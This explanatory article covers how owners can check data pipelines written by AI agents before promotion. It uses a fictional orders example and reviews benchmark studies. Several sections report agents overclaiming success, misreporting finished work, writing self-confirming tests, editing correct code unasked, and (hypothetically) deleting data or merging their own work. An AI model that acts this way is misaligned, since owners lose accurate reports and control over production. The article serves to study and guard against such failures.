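# Checking data and pipeline code produced by AI agents before they reach production

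## What has to be shown correct, and why the agent's word is not enough

A data pipeline is a chain of transformations that turns raw records into tables that people and programs can use. In a table of orders, for example, each row might represent one order, with columns for its number, customer, date and amount. Each transformation, usually a query in the database language SQL or a function in Python, takes one or more tables and returns a new one. One step might remove test orders, the next might add each customer's country, and the last might total the day's sales. A dashboard, a finance team or a machine-learning model usually reads only the final tables.

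Companies keep these tables in a warehouse, a lake or a lakehouse. *Lakehouse* (Armbrust, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the three relate; most of its authors work at Databricks, which sells a lakehouse. A data warehouse is a central database that collects records from a company's operational systems and fits them to a fixed structure as they arrive. A data lake keeps records in cheap storage as files in open formats, and leaves structure and most questions of quality to whoever reads them later. A lakehouse adds a layer to these files that records which ones make up each version of each table. This layer allows warehouse features such as transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, and the ability to restore earlier versions.

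An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It writes pipeline code, runs it, reads the results or error messages, and tries again. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole job as it appears in ELT-Bench, a set of 100 test tasks. The agent reads the connection details for databases, web services and files, and writes the configuration for copying their contents into a warehouse. It starts the copying jobs and polls them until they succeed. Then it reads a specification of the tables it must deliver, and writes and runs the SQL to create each one.

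Agents also repair pipelines they did not build. Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the likely cause of every monitored failure in the company's internal pipelines, tests a fix and opens a pull request (a code change proposed for review). Snowflake says this takes under 16 minutes on average. Databricks sells a comparable agent, Genie Code, which builds pipelines, debugs failures and maintains production systems, according to Gilbane's *Databricks launches Genie Code* (2026).

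"Production" means the code and tables the business relies on, and promotion is the step at which new code or tables replace them. At Snowflake, a person still decides whether to promote a change. The owner is whoever answers for the production tables and sets the conditions for a change. An owner who treats the agent as untrusted, whether the worry is mistakes or malice, accepts its work only on evidence the owner can check without relying on the agent's word. In a survey by dbt Labs (2026), which makes a widely used data transformation tool, 71% of data professionals named incorrect or hallucinated outputs reaching stakeholders as a top concern.

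### An orders pipeline with two faults

Suppose a retailer's pipeline produces two tables. The first, `clean_orders`, joins orders to customers by looking up each order's customer number in a customer table and adding that customer's details to the order. It should have one row per order (what one row represents is called the table's grain). The second, `daily_revenue`, adds up the amounts in `clean_orders` for each day. Over the year, 200,000 customers place 1,000,000 valid orders averaging $50 after refunds, so the daily figures should sum to $50.0 million. The pipeline's owner asks an agent to rewrite it, and the rewrite may contain either of two faults.

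Fault 1 is in the join. A join returns one row for every match. In the customer table, 2,000 customers appear twice, perhaps because a change of address created a second record, and the agent's code joins to that table without removing the duplicates. Each customer places five orders on average, so 10,000 orders match twice and `clean_orders` gains 10,000 rows. At $50 a row, reported revenue rises to $50.5 million.

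Fault 2 is in the filter that should keep valid orders. The agent keeps only orders with the status "completed", but the owner also counts 20,000 "partially refunded" orders as valid, in which the customer returned one item and kept the rest. The filter drops these orders, which average $50 like the others, so the reported revenue is $49.0 million.

| Version | Rows in `clean_orders` | Revenue for the year |
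|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000,000 | $50.0M |
| Fault 1, duplicated customers | 1,010,000 | $50.5M |
| Fault 2, missing partial refunds | 980,000 | $49.0M |

Both runs finish without an error message, which makes these silent errors. The average day brings in about $137,000, and the faults move that figure by roughly $1,400 and $2,700, which ordinary variation between a Monday and a Saturday could easily hide. If the agent made both mistakes, and the refunds fell evenly across customers, the total would be about $49.5 million, which is closer to the truth than the total with Fault 2 alone.

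### Code and tables need separate evidence

The agent delivers both the pipeline code and the tables that the code produces. Evidence that the code is correct does not establish that the tables are, or vice versa. Sometimes the model also fills in values itself without a formula, such as a product category that it infers from a description.

For example, the join from Fault 1 would produce a correct `clean_orders` if the customer table had no duplicates. An owner who checked every row would find no errors, but the code would still overcount as soon as one customer had two records.

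Correct code can also produce wrong results when its input changes. Suppose the join and the filter are both sound, but the upstream payment system starts sending amounts in cents. The code still adds up the amount column correctly, and revenue is now a hundred times too large. Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (half of them work at Bauplan Labs, which sells a lakehouse for agents and people). A source column changes from whole numbers to decimals, and the first query still runs, but the next step breaks because it assumes whole numbers. They also point out that a daily pipeline can fail one day and succeed the next with no change to its code. A pipeline's behaviour depends on that day's source data as well as its code, whereas in much ordinary software the code accounts for nearly all of the behaviour.

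Promoting code and promoting tables commit the owner to different things. Accepting a pull request puts code into production, and the next time that code runs, it builds the tables from inputs that nobody has seen yet. Some lakehouses also let an engineer merge a branch, an isolated version of the tables, so the tables that go into production are the ones the engineer inspected. Evidence about those rows is enough to support today's figures, but it doesn't show that tomorrow's run will be correct.

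### Finished, well formed and correct

When people say a pipeline succeeded, they may mean that it finished, that its output is well formed, or that its output is correct. A run has finished when every step has executed and no program has raised an error. The output is well formed if the table exists, has the columns and types that downstream code expects, and has empty cells only where the owner allows them. It is correct if it holds the values the owner wanted, which is what matters to the finance team. Both versions of the faulty orders pipeline finish and produce well-formed tables with wrong revenue.

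*ELT-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the 100 tasks, sorted the agents' failures in the transformation stage along similar lines. Some agents stopped before they had created a table, and some wrote code that the transformation tool could not compile. An owner can find both kinds of failure by reading a log. In the remaining category, which the paper calls SQL semantic errors, the agent created a table successfully, but the table was incorrect.

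When Zanoli and colleagues later ran the same tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by now an older model, they found that most failures were quiet. The agent loaded the source data correctly in 96 of the 100 tasks. Of those 96, 6 had missing tables and 81 produced output that failed a column-by-column comparison with the expected values. The comparison itself was wrong in many places, and in 12 of the 81 tasks every mismatch came from the benchmark rather than the agent. In the other 69, the agent delivered tables with at least one real mistake of its own. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the result shows that code running and producing a table is weak evidence that the table is correct.

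Several of the benchmark's own errors also concern what "correct" means. One task asked for a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent computed a fraction, 0.0441 for Aruba, but the expected answer was a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values differed by exactly a factor of 100. Zanoli and colleagues count this as a correct answer that the benchmark wrongly rejected, which seems fair, since the task didn't specify a format. But a dashboard that adds a percent sign to the agent's number would show growth of 0.04%, and inspecting the code alone could not have revealed which format was needed.

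For 30 other columns, the expected values matched no reasonable reading of the task. Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write the SQL for those columns independently, from the specification and the source data. On average, any two engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns. These were the hardest columns in the set, so the figure doesn't show how often engineers would agree on ordinary work. Still, competent engineers with full access to the data often produced different tables from the same description. If an owner has never written down whether a partially refunded order counts, the agent has to guess.

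### What the agent's report is worth

Agents usually say that the work is done, but they also say this when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. The paper measures this on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps where a program inspects the database afterwards, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the score. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false success made up 75.8% of failures. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

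An agent can overstate its success even when the tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request the user cared about tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy. In another case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The agent had described its edit accurately, but the page still requested 100 findings at a time, so the user's problem remained. Overstated success of this general kind accounts for 235 (69.3%) of the claims in the study.

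Agents can overclaim without setting out to deceive. Those in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did so with no pressure or instruction to lie. According to the same paper, the developers acknowledge the problem: Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. These studies cover software and app tasks, so their rates may not carry over to pipelines.

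Pipelines add a difficulty of their own because an agent can build the same misunderstanding of the data into both the code and its test. An agent that believes "valid" means "completed" will write a filter that keeps only completed orders. If the owner asks it for a test, it may well write one confirming that every row in `clean_orders` has the status "completed". The test passes and the agent reports this truthfully, but revenue is still $1 million short. Having a second reader check the transcript helps less than one might hope, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges took confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete.

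### Proof-carrying code, and how far it stretches

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when programs began to arrive over networks from strangers. George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that the recipient check a proof about a program instead of asking who wrote it. Necula's 1997 paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes how the consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy stating which operations the program may perform, under what preconditions, and what must hold when it starts and when it returns. The producer writes the program, and both sides compute from the program and the policy the same logical formula, which guarantees compliance if it is true. The producer attaches a formal proof of the formula to the program, and the consumer only has to check that proof.

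This division of labour is attractive because finding a proof can be slow and may need human help, while a short, simple program can check one quickly. The consumer checks once and can then run the program any number of times. It has to trust only its checker and the soundness of its own policy. Necula calls a cryptographic signature weak by comparison, because it establishes that a trusted person or compiler produced the code, and trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. If somebody tampers with a program and its proof and the result still passes the check, the altered program is safe too.

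Tagliabue and Greco (2025), both of Bauplan Labs, apply the idea to pipelines in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. The agent is the producer, and the data engineer who owns the lakehouse is the consumer. Instead of a proof checker, the engineer writes a verifier, a program that inspects a branch and accepts or rejects it. In their prototype, they deliberately broke a pipeline with incompatible versions of two Python libraries and let an agent read the logs, query the tables and attempt a repair. Success rates varied greatly between models, and the failed attempts did not harm the lakehouse. Tagliabue and Greco present this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark.

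They also ask whether an agent could push silent bugs into production, and answer no, or at least no more than humans can. The prototype gives that answer little support, because its fault was incompatible libraries, which crash the run and are therefore easy to notice. Whether the same arrangement stops a silent error depends entirely on what the owner has the verifier check. For example, a verifier that only requires `daily_revenue` to have one positive figure for each day would accept both faulty versions of the orders pipeline.

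Tagliabue and Greco say that data verifiers have less to do with formal properties than with the business context of the tables. This weakens the analogy. In Necula's worked example, a function adds up the integers in a list, and the proof shows that it reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the same policy. Such a proof is enough when the concern is corrupted memory, but an owner of revenue figures needs the sum to be right. Someone has to supply the rule that partially refunded orders count, because no system of logic contains it.

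The other weakness is that a verifier tests only the tables that one run produced. Necula's proof holds for every run that meets the precondition, so the consumer never has to check again. A verifier may find no duplicate orders in today's `clean_orders`, but the join may still double a customer's orders tomorrow. Passing is therefore evidence about a table and falls well short of a proof about the code, so the owner has to repeat the check at every run. The check is still independent, as in Necula's scheme, because the verifier computes its answer from the tables and the owner does not need the agent's account of what it did.

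A companion paper, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), argues that the bottleneck for trustworthy data engineering is now infrastructure and no longer intelligence. It opens with two fears: an agent that drops a table and an agent that pollutes the lake with hallucinated data. Good infrastructure deals with the first, because an agent that can write only to a branch cannot delete anything in production. It does much less about the second, and by itself it does nothing about Fault 2, because the branch, the run and the merge would all work as designed and the finance team would still read $49.0 million.

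## How agent-built pipelines go wrong, and how often

The orders pipeline is fictional, but on realistic tasks agents make mistakes much like its two faults. The most detailed count comes from ELT-Bench, whose 100 tasks call for 203 finished tables. A table passes only if every column matches the expected values.

The early results, from 2025, were poor. One of the agents, SWE-Agent, lets a language model edit files and run commands. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it loaded the source data correctly in 37% of the tasks and got 2 of the 203 tables right (about 1%). When Zanoli and colleagues later ran SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it loaded the data correctly in 96% of the tasks and got 46 tables right (22.66%). After they corrected mistakes in the benchmark, the same agent and model got 66 tables right (32.51%).

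The agent did much better column by column, matching 1,854 of 2,202 columns (84%) on the corrected benchmark. But the tables average about eleven columns each, so most of them had at least one wrong column. The stricter count, of whole tables, usually matters more to an owner, because a finance team that relies on a wrong column isn't helped by the others being correct.

### The mistakes the agent made

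Zanoli and colleagues had a second agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, examine the 660 columns that failed the original comparison. For each column, it compared the first agent's SQL and values with the expected values, then tried to write SQL that reproduced the expected values exactly, succeeding for 630 columns. A data engineer read all the second agent's reports and assigned each column a cause. The first agent was at fault in 442 columns (67.0%).

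| Cause | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed SQL logic | 221 | Asked for the film with the highest replacement cost, the agent keeps a single row although several films tie |
| Wrong type of join | 157 | The join keeps only rows with a match in both tables, and valid rows disappear |
| Wrong data source | 38 | The agent reads the right table but takes the wrong column |
| Missing domain knowledge | 16 | The agent takes "winnings" to mean race victories, when it means points earned |
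| Wrong keys | 6 | The agent generates row identifiers by a different method, so its rows don't line up with the expected ones |
| Mishandled empty cells | 4 | The agent sorts a column without putting the empty values first, as the task requires |

Flawed logic and wrong joins account for 378 of the 442 columns, or 86%. (The paper gives 57.3%, which is their share of all 660 mismatches.) Zanoli and colleagues conclude that agents generally understand what they have to compute but make mistakes writing the SQL. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because "flawed SQL logic" includes wrong formulas and inverted conditions, and an agent that misunderstood a column's definition would also write a wrong formula. People also found the categories hard to tell apart. Three annotators who independently sorted 50 of the columns agreed on the exact cause 79.3% of the time, compared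 with 94.7% on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

Many of the mistakes happened because the agent assumed what the data looked like and didn't check. It filtered for "USA" in a column that contained "United States". It also trimmed spaces and changed capital letters when the task required leaving them alone. A filter that matches nothing doesn't cause a database error, so the run continues with the rows missing. Fault 2 has a similar cause. If the agent had listed the distinct statuses in the orders table, it would have seen "partially refunded", though it would still have had to guess whether to count those orders.

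### When the expected values are wrong

The other 218 mismatched columns (33.0%) came from flaws in the benchmark. Zanoli and colleagues found at least one such column in 67 of the 81 tasks they audited. In 156 columns, the scoring program rejected values equivalent to the expected ones, as it did with the growth rate for Aruba. Another 32 had ambiguous descriptions. One of these columns was for the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season", but a football season spans two calendar years. The agent counted wins in 2009/2010, while the expected values apparently came from 2010/2011, and the counts matched for only about 40% of teams.

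No reasonable reading could explain the expected values in the last 30 columns. One of these columns is meant to mark a post on a discussion site with a 1 if "the most influential user" wrote it. The expected values mark 56 posts, all by two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who rank about 306th on the site. Zanoli and colleagues tried five definitions that made more sense, such as the highest reputation or the most posts, but none reproduced the expected column.

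These failed attempts still matched the expected values in 98.07% to 99.74% of rows. Only 56 of the site's 91,966 posts have a 1, so a column of all zeros would match 99.94%. A 98% match is therefore almost no evidence that the column identifies the right user.

Some of the expected tables even contained duplicate rows, a form of Fault 1, so correct SQL failed the comparison. An owner who compares an agent's table with the one already in production could likewise reject a correct table, because the old one may contain an error that the agent fixed.

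### Results with models from 2026

Newer models do better. Snowflake and Bespoke Labs built a benchmark called data-eng-bench, whose 103 tasks share one retail data warehouse with 579 source tables. In 84 tasks the agent builds new tables, and in 19 it repairs a table whose code is subtly broken. The agent gets credit for a task only if its results pass every one of 10 to 50 hidden checks. Snowflake's own agent, CoCo, solved an average of 73.8% of the tasks per attempt when running Anthropic's Opus 5, 64.1% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

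Snowflake helped design the test and sells the agent that came first, so its ranking of agents deserves some suspicion. The failure rate is more believable, because a vendor has little reason to make its own product look worse. The tasks differ from those in ELT-Bench, so the gap between 32.51% and 73.8% doesn't measure progress. But ELT-Bench's figure is clearly out of date for the best agents, and about one attempt in four still fails. Results also vary from run to run. With Opus 5, CoCo solved only 64.1% of the tasks on all three attempts.

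*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the remaining difficulty lies in business rules. The Google researchers simulated seven companies' databases, along with the policy memos and glossaries a real company would have. They then asked 256 analytical questions. A single query can answer each one, so the tasks are smaller than building a pipeline. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% correctly when it saw only the table definitions, and 71.2% when it also saw the single most relevant document. When it could search all the documents and run queries as it went, it answered 88.8% correctly.

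Of the remaining failures, 56% were differences of format, such as returning a customer's name where the reference had an ID. Counting those as correct brings the score to 94%. In the other failures, the models tended to miss a second rule, read a stale or partial table, or apply an incomplete date or status filter. In a simulated music store, for example, a model excluded test accounts, as one document required, but missed the rule in another document that a six-hour outage should also be excluded. This is essentially Fault 2, and it still occurs in a very recent model with access to every document.

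### Pipelines that work once

A pipeline can pass a test and then corrupt its table the next day, even if its code hasn't changed. Many production pipelines are incremental, which means that each run reads only the newly arrived records and updates the existing table. Suppose the revenue pipeline adds the total of each new batch to the day's revenue. If the connection drops and the sending system delivers a $50 order twice, the pipeline counts it twice and the day's revenue is $50 too high. The error didn't appear in the test because every order there arrived once.

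In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) reviewed seven benchmarks in which agents produce something meant to run more than once, and found that all seven grade it after a single run on fixed data. Kothari then asked eleven models to write incremental pipelines for 40 tasks. Each agent could revise its script up to twice, using feedback from a test on a fixed set of records. Kothari then reran the finished scripts, delivering the same records late, out of order, twice, or after a crash. In another variant, a batch of old records arrived again together with some that had been missing. The correct final table depends only on the complete set of records, so Kothari could grade every run of a task against one table computed from all of them.

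Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed the single run. Of the pipelines that passed, 7.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 16.7% of Opus 5's, 48.2% of Sonnet 5's and 79.2% of those from Mistral's Codestral silently produced a wrong table under at least one delivery pattern. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 40 tasks (the 95% interval for Opus 5 is 8.5% to 26.4%), but the difference between the two best models and the rest is large.

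Kothari chose tasks that expose this weakness and told the agents nothing about late or repeated records, reasoning that real requests for a revenue table rarely mention them either. The rates therefore measure how often an agent guards against the problem without being asked, not how often production pipelines fail.

Warning the agent helps, though it can also lead to more crashes. For one model, a warning in the prompt cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%, while crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. Counting both kinds, failures fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. An owner should still prefer the warned agent, because people are more likely to notice a crash than an inflated revenue figure.

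Kothari also gave five of the tasks to four practising engineers. The engineers failed mostly when records arrived out of order, whereas the models were weakest when records arrived twice or after a crash. The sample is tiny, and one model went against the pattern on the same tasks. If the pattern holds up, a reviewer who looks for the mistakes colleagues make may overlook the ones agents make.

### The same wrong answer five times

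An owner can catch random mistakes by having an agent do the same job several times and comparing the results, but Mehta (2026) found in *Confident and Wrong* that many mistakes are not random. Mehta, who works at Snowflake, gave four models 50 bug reports from five established Python projects and ran each model five times on each report. In the table below, the "submit rate" is the share of runs in which the agent returned a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the "resolve rate" is the share in which the patch passed the project's tests.

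| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

The last column counts tasks on which the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passed, which Mehta calls silent semantic failures. These tasks account for 80% of Llama 4's unsuccessful runs and 68% of GPT-5's. Ranking the agents only by how often they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks. Gemini returned no patch in 30% of its runs, but an owner can see that kind of failure.

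In one task, a library was silently converting a certain kind of array into another type, and the fix was to delete the conversion. In all five runs, Claude misread the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning about it, and spent 30 to 50 steps per run. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way but was faster.

Mehta compared the wrong patches within each task to see whether the agent had repeated itself. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, they scored between 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from different tasks. Overlap in the text was much lower, at 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.01 for different tasks. Mehta calls the patches "nearly identical", which seems too strong for text that overlaps so little. Using different tasks as the baseline also makes the repetition look greater, since any two patches for the same bug will probably touch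 the same part of the code. The agents repeated the general idea of the fix, which is enough to make agreement between runs misleading.

Adding a model from a different company is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because models can fail on the same tasks. On 7 of the 50 tasks, at least three of the four models failed silently, and on 8 no model succeeded in any run. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case with company data. One question asked for the number of bronze-level loyalty members on August 21. The main customer table held only current levels, because an event on August 26 had overwritten the earlier ones, which remained in a separate history table. Claude Opus 5.5 used the current levels in all 12 of its runs and counted 880 members instead of 826. The draft reference answer was also 880 until an audit against the simulation's log exposed the error.

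Mehta tried two simple remedies, asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing or to write a failing test first. Neither changed the resolve rate by more than two percentage points. The test-first instruction reduced GPT-5's silent failures, but only from 19 tasks to 16.

Mehta also tested whether agents can leave correct code alone. On 10 of the tasks, Mehta applied the right fix in advance but still gave the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Depending on the model, the agent edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 was the only model that regularly declined to act, doing so in 40% of its runs. A data team could easily create the same situation by assigning an agent a complaint about a table that a colleague has already fixed.

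These percentages come from general Python bugs, one simple agent program and models that have since been replaced, so they may not apply to pipelines. A patch can also pass a project's tests and still be wrong. But the loyalty members case shows that repeated agreement on a wrong answer also occurs with tables and with a much newer model.

### Error messages that became content

Agents that run unattended can also turn a technical error into believable data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including nightly summaries of stored notes. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other automated checks, but in every incident something failed while the automated indicators showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between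 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were eventually noticed by a person reading the system's output.

The clearest example began with one malformed character in text collected from the web. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the service returned an error. The program making the request wrote the error to the same channel as its results, so the next step saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a finding from the notes. Another model, asked to identify themes across the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send error messages to a separate channel.

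Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A pipeline that uses a model to fill in product categories could fail the same way. If an error message ends up in a product's description, the model may well return a category anyway, and it will look like any other in the column.

A system can report a false success without a model inventing anything. In another of Wu's incidents, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a simple backup program sent out leftover headings in place of the review and recorded in the status file that the model had succeeded. For months, 67 of the checks also passed every time because they ran an empty piece of code. The instructions for each check were stored under a name that the checking program didn't read. The problem became apparent when somebody deliberately broke a rule and the check for it still passed.

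Wu's study has serious limits. It covers one system on one computer, run by one person with an AI collaborator. The same two classified the incidents, without independent annotators, and the AI drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The 70% figure may partly reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu also left out failures that a test caught early, which makes the tests look less effective than they were, and the study doesn't include failures that nobody has noticed yet. It is best read as evidence that thousands of checks can pass while the system produces output that a reader would recognise as wrong.

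Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. Automated checks mostly catch the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, so listing those kinds is useful.

### What each failure looks like from outside

The table below applies the main kinds of failure to the orders pipeline. All of them are silent errors.

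| Failure | In the orders pipeline | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong join | Duplicate customer records repeat some orders, or orders without a customer record vanish | The row count and totals shift slightly, and each remaining row looks normal |
| Wrong filter | The agent leaves out partially refunded orders | There are fewer rows and a lower total, but every row that remains is correct |
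| Wrong definition | The agent assigns revenue to the day of the order, while finance uses the day of payment | The row count and yearly total look about right, but daily figures disagree with another team's report |
| Wrong unit | Amounts arrive in cents and the code treats them as dollars | Values are off by a constant factor, which is obvious in total revenue and easy to miss in a growth rate |
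| Invented values | A model assigns a product category from an error message | The column is full and well formatted, but nothing in the source supports some of the values |
| Stale or partial output | One country's orders fail to load, or the table still holds yesterday's rows | The table has the right columns, but the latest date is old or one group is unusually small |
| Input counted twice | The payment system resends a batch after a lost connection | The first run is correct, and a day's revenue jumps after a retry |

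## Writing the acceptance criteria before the agent starts

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a change must meet before the owner will promote it. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to "rewrite the orders pipeline so that it reports daily revenue from valid orders". The request leaves open whether partially refunded orders count as valid. The owner should decide this before seeing any output, because someone who has already seen a plausible total of $49.5 million may write a condition that this total happens to meet.

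### From a request to criteria

For each output table, the owner needs to decide what one row represents, which rows belong in it and how to calculate each measure. The owner also needs to name an outside figure that the totals should match, the tables that must not change, and the actions the agent may take. For the orders pipeline, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | In the orders pipeline | What it would expose |
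|---|---|---|
| Grain and key | `clean_orders` has one row per order, and no order number is empty or repeated. `daily_revenue` has one row per day | Fault 1, because 10,000 order numbers appear twice |
| Rows to keep | Every source order marked "completed" or "partially refunded" appears | Fault 2, because 20,000 orders are missing |
| Rows to drop | No test or cancelled order appears | A filter that is too loose |
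| Measure | Revenue is the amount charged minus refunds, in dollars, on the day of the order | Amounts in cents, or revenue on the wrong day |
| Totals | The year's revenue is within 0.1% of the $50.0 million in the finance ledger | Either fault, or both together |
| Unchanged tables | The source tables and all production tables are the same afterwards | An agent that deletes duplicate customers to make its join work |
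| Permitted actions | The agent may read the source tables and write and run code on its own branch. It may not merge or edit the criteria | An agent that promotes its own work |

The criterion for Fault 1 requires no business knowledge beyond the grain, but the one for Fault 2 depends on the owner's rule about partial refunds. If the owner doesn't know whether finance assigns revenue to the day of the order or the day of payment, they should ask before the agent starts.

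The tolerance on the total matters too. At 1.5% instead of 0.1%, the check would still reject Fault 2, which lowers revenue by 2%. But it would accept Fault 1 alone, and also the two faults together, because they partly cancel and leave the total only about 1% low. With both faults present, the output would still fail both the key and row criteria.

### The verifier as a function

Tagliabue and Greco define the verifier as a function that takes a branch and returns true or false (`Branch → bool`). The branch can be merged only if the result is true. For the orders pipeline, the verifier would query the tables on the agent's branch, for example to count repeated order numbers, and return true only if every criterion holds.

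A verifier that returns only "false" is awkward to work with, so a practical one also reports which condition failed and on how many rows. If the verifier crashes or cannot read a table, the owner should treat that as a rejection, because the check hasn't established anything.

### The Bauplan repair prototype

Tagliabue and Greco's prototype demonstrates a verifier. Its pipeline starts from two public tables, one of New York taxi trips and one of the city's taxi zones. The first step joins them into table A, and the second turns A into table B. Each step declares the Python version and libraries it needs.

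The fault is modeled on a real one. The release of NumPy 2.0, a library for numerical work, caused crashes in programs that used pandas 2.0, a library for handling tables. A script starts the pipeline with these mismatched versions, and the run fails. The run takes place on a temporary branch, which the platform merges only if the run succeeds, so anyone reading production still sees the earlier versions of A and B.

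In a sample run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then diagnosed the problem from the logs and tables, changed the declared environment, and ran code on debugging branches made from production data. When the agent produced an answer, a deterministic check outside its loop decided whether the branch was safe to merge. In Tagliabue and colleagues' companion paper, the platform runs the verifier as a first sanity check, and an engineer then reviews the branch and confirms the merge.

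The prototype shows only that the approach is feasible. Tagliabue and Greco give no success rates, and they assume that the owner's verifier checks for the right things.

That assumption can be wrong even when the bug is a crash. A verifier that checked only whether A and B exist and contain rows would distinguish the broken pipeline from a repaired one, but it would also accept a pipeline where the agent stopped the crash by deleting the lines that caused it. A better criterion for this repair is that A and B match the output of the last successful run on the same source data, since fixing a library version shouldn't change any taxi trip records.

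### Checking actions, tables and answers

Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria on a larger scale in *Skill Issues*. A language model generated 780 tasks, each paired with its own verifier. In 365 tasks the agent only reads data, and in the other 415 it changes data, for example by building a pipeline or loading new records. Two of the four authors work at Bauplan, and the agents worked on its platform.

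Each verifier can check the record of the agent's commands for steps the task requires or forbids. It can also check the state of the tables after the agent has finished, and it can check the final answer, using exact text matches for some requirements and a second language model as judge for others.

In one read-only task, a user asks for the distribution of categories in a table of customer support tickets and for any anomalies. The verifier forbids the agent from running a pipeline and asserts that the ticket table is unchanged afterwards. Every read-only task has at least one forbidden action and one such assertion, because the program that generates the tasks rejects any that lack either. If an agent avoids a forbidden command but does the same damage another way, comparing the table before and after catches it.

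The check in the same task can also reject a correct answer. The answer must contain the exact words "distribution of ticket categories", so a reply that gave the right counts under the heading "Tickets by category" would fail.

A second task is to build a table of subway journeys with one row per pair of stations, leaving out trips that start and end at the same station and records without positive ridership. Its verifier is close to what the orders pipeline needs. It checks that the table exists on the agent's own branch and that the agent didn't create it in production. It also checks for the seven required columns, but allows extra ones. Then it recomputes the whole table from the source and compares the two in both directions to catch both missing and unexpected rows. It rounds the numbers to six decimal places before comparing them, so harmless differences in arithmetic don't cause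 a rejection.

Recomputing the table in the verifier is a strong check, but it means writing a second solution to the task. This is worthwhile when the agent's code has to be fast, incremental or easy to maintain and the verifier's code can be slow and simple. It helps little if the same person or model wrote both solutions and misread the request both times.

Schneider and colleagues used the verifiers to improve "skills", the written instructions that teach an agent how to use the platform. An optimisation program repeatedly rewrote six skills and kept the versions with which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best. On tasks held out from this process, scores were on average 12.0% higher than with the original instructions, and 28.6% higher for the most improved skill.

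They call these results preliminary because they tried only one model. The score is the fraction of checks passed, so an agent that passes nine checks out of ten scores 0.9, even though an owner would reject its work. Some checks test whether the agent used the expected skill, and part of the optimisation was getting it to do so. The study is therefore good evidence that owners can write detailed criteria for changes to tables, but weak evidence about how often those criteria catch a wrong change. Domain experts did review a sample of the tasks to judge whether passing the checks showed that the user got what they wanted.

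### Why the agent shouldn't write its own checks

Recent studies of general programming suggest that if an owner let the agent write the verifier to save time, the verifier's results would be a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in stages. When an agent ended a stage with its own test passing, the benchmark's hidden tests for the new feature passed only 52.7% of the time. After a stage that had failed, the figure fell to 24.5%. Among runs on the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed in 52.9% of those that ended with the agent's test passing and 47.9% of those that ended with it failing, so the agent's test hardly distinguished good work from bad.

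*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code together and revises both. Most of its failed attempts pass the agent's own tests but fail tests it never saw. The paper's explanation is that revision doesn't reveal what the tests leave out, so the code and tests can agree with each other and still be incomplete. For example, if an agent filters for "completed" orders and tests only for "completed" orders, its tests will pass even if the code should include other orders.

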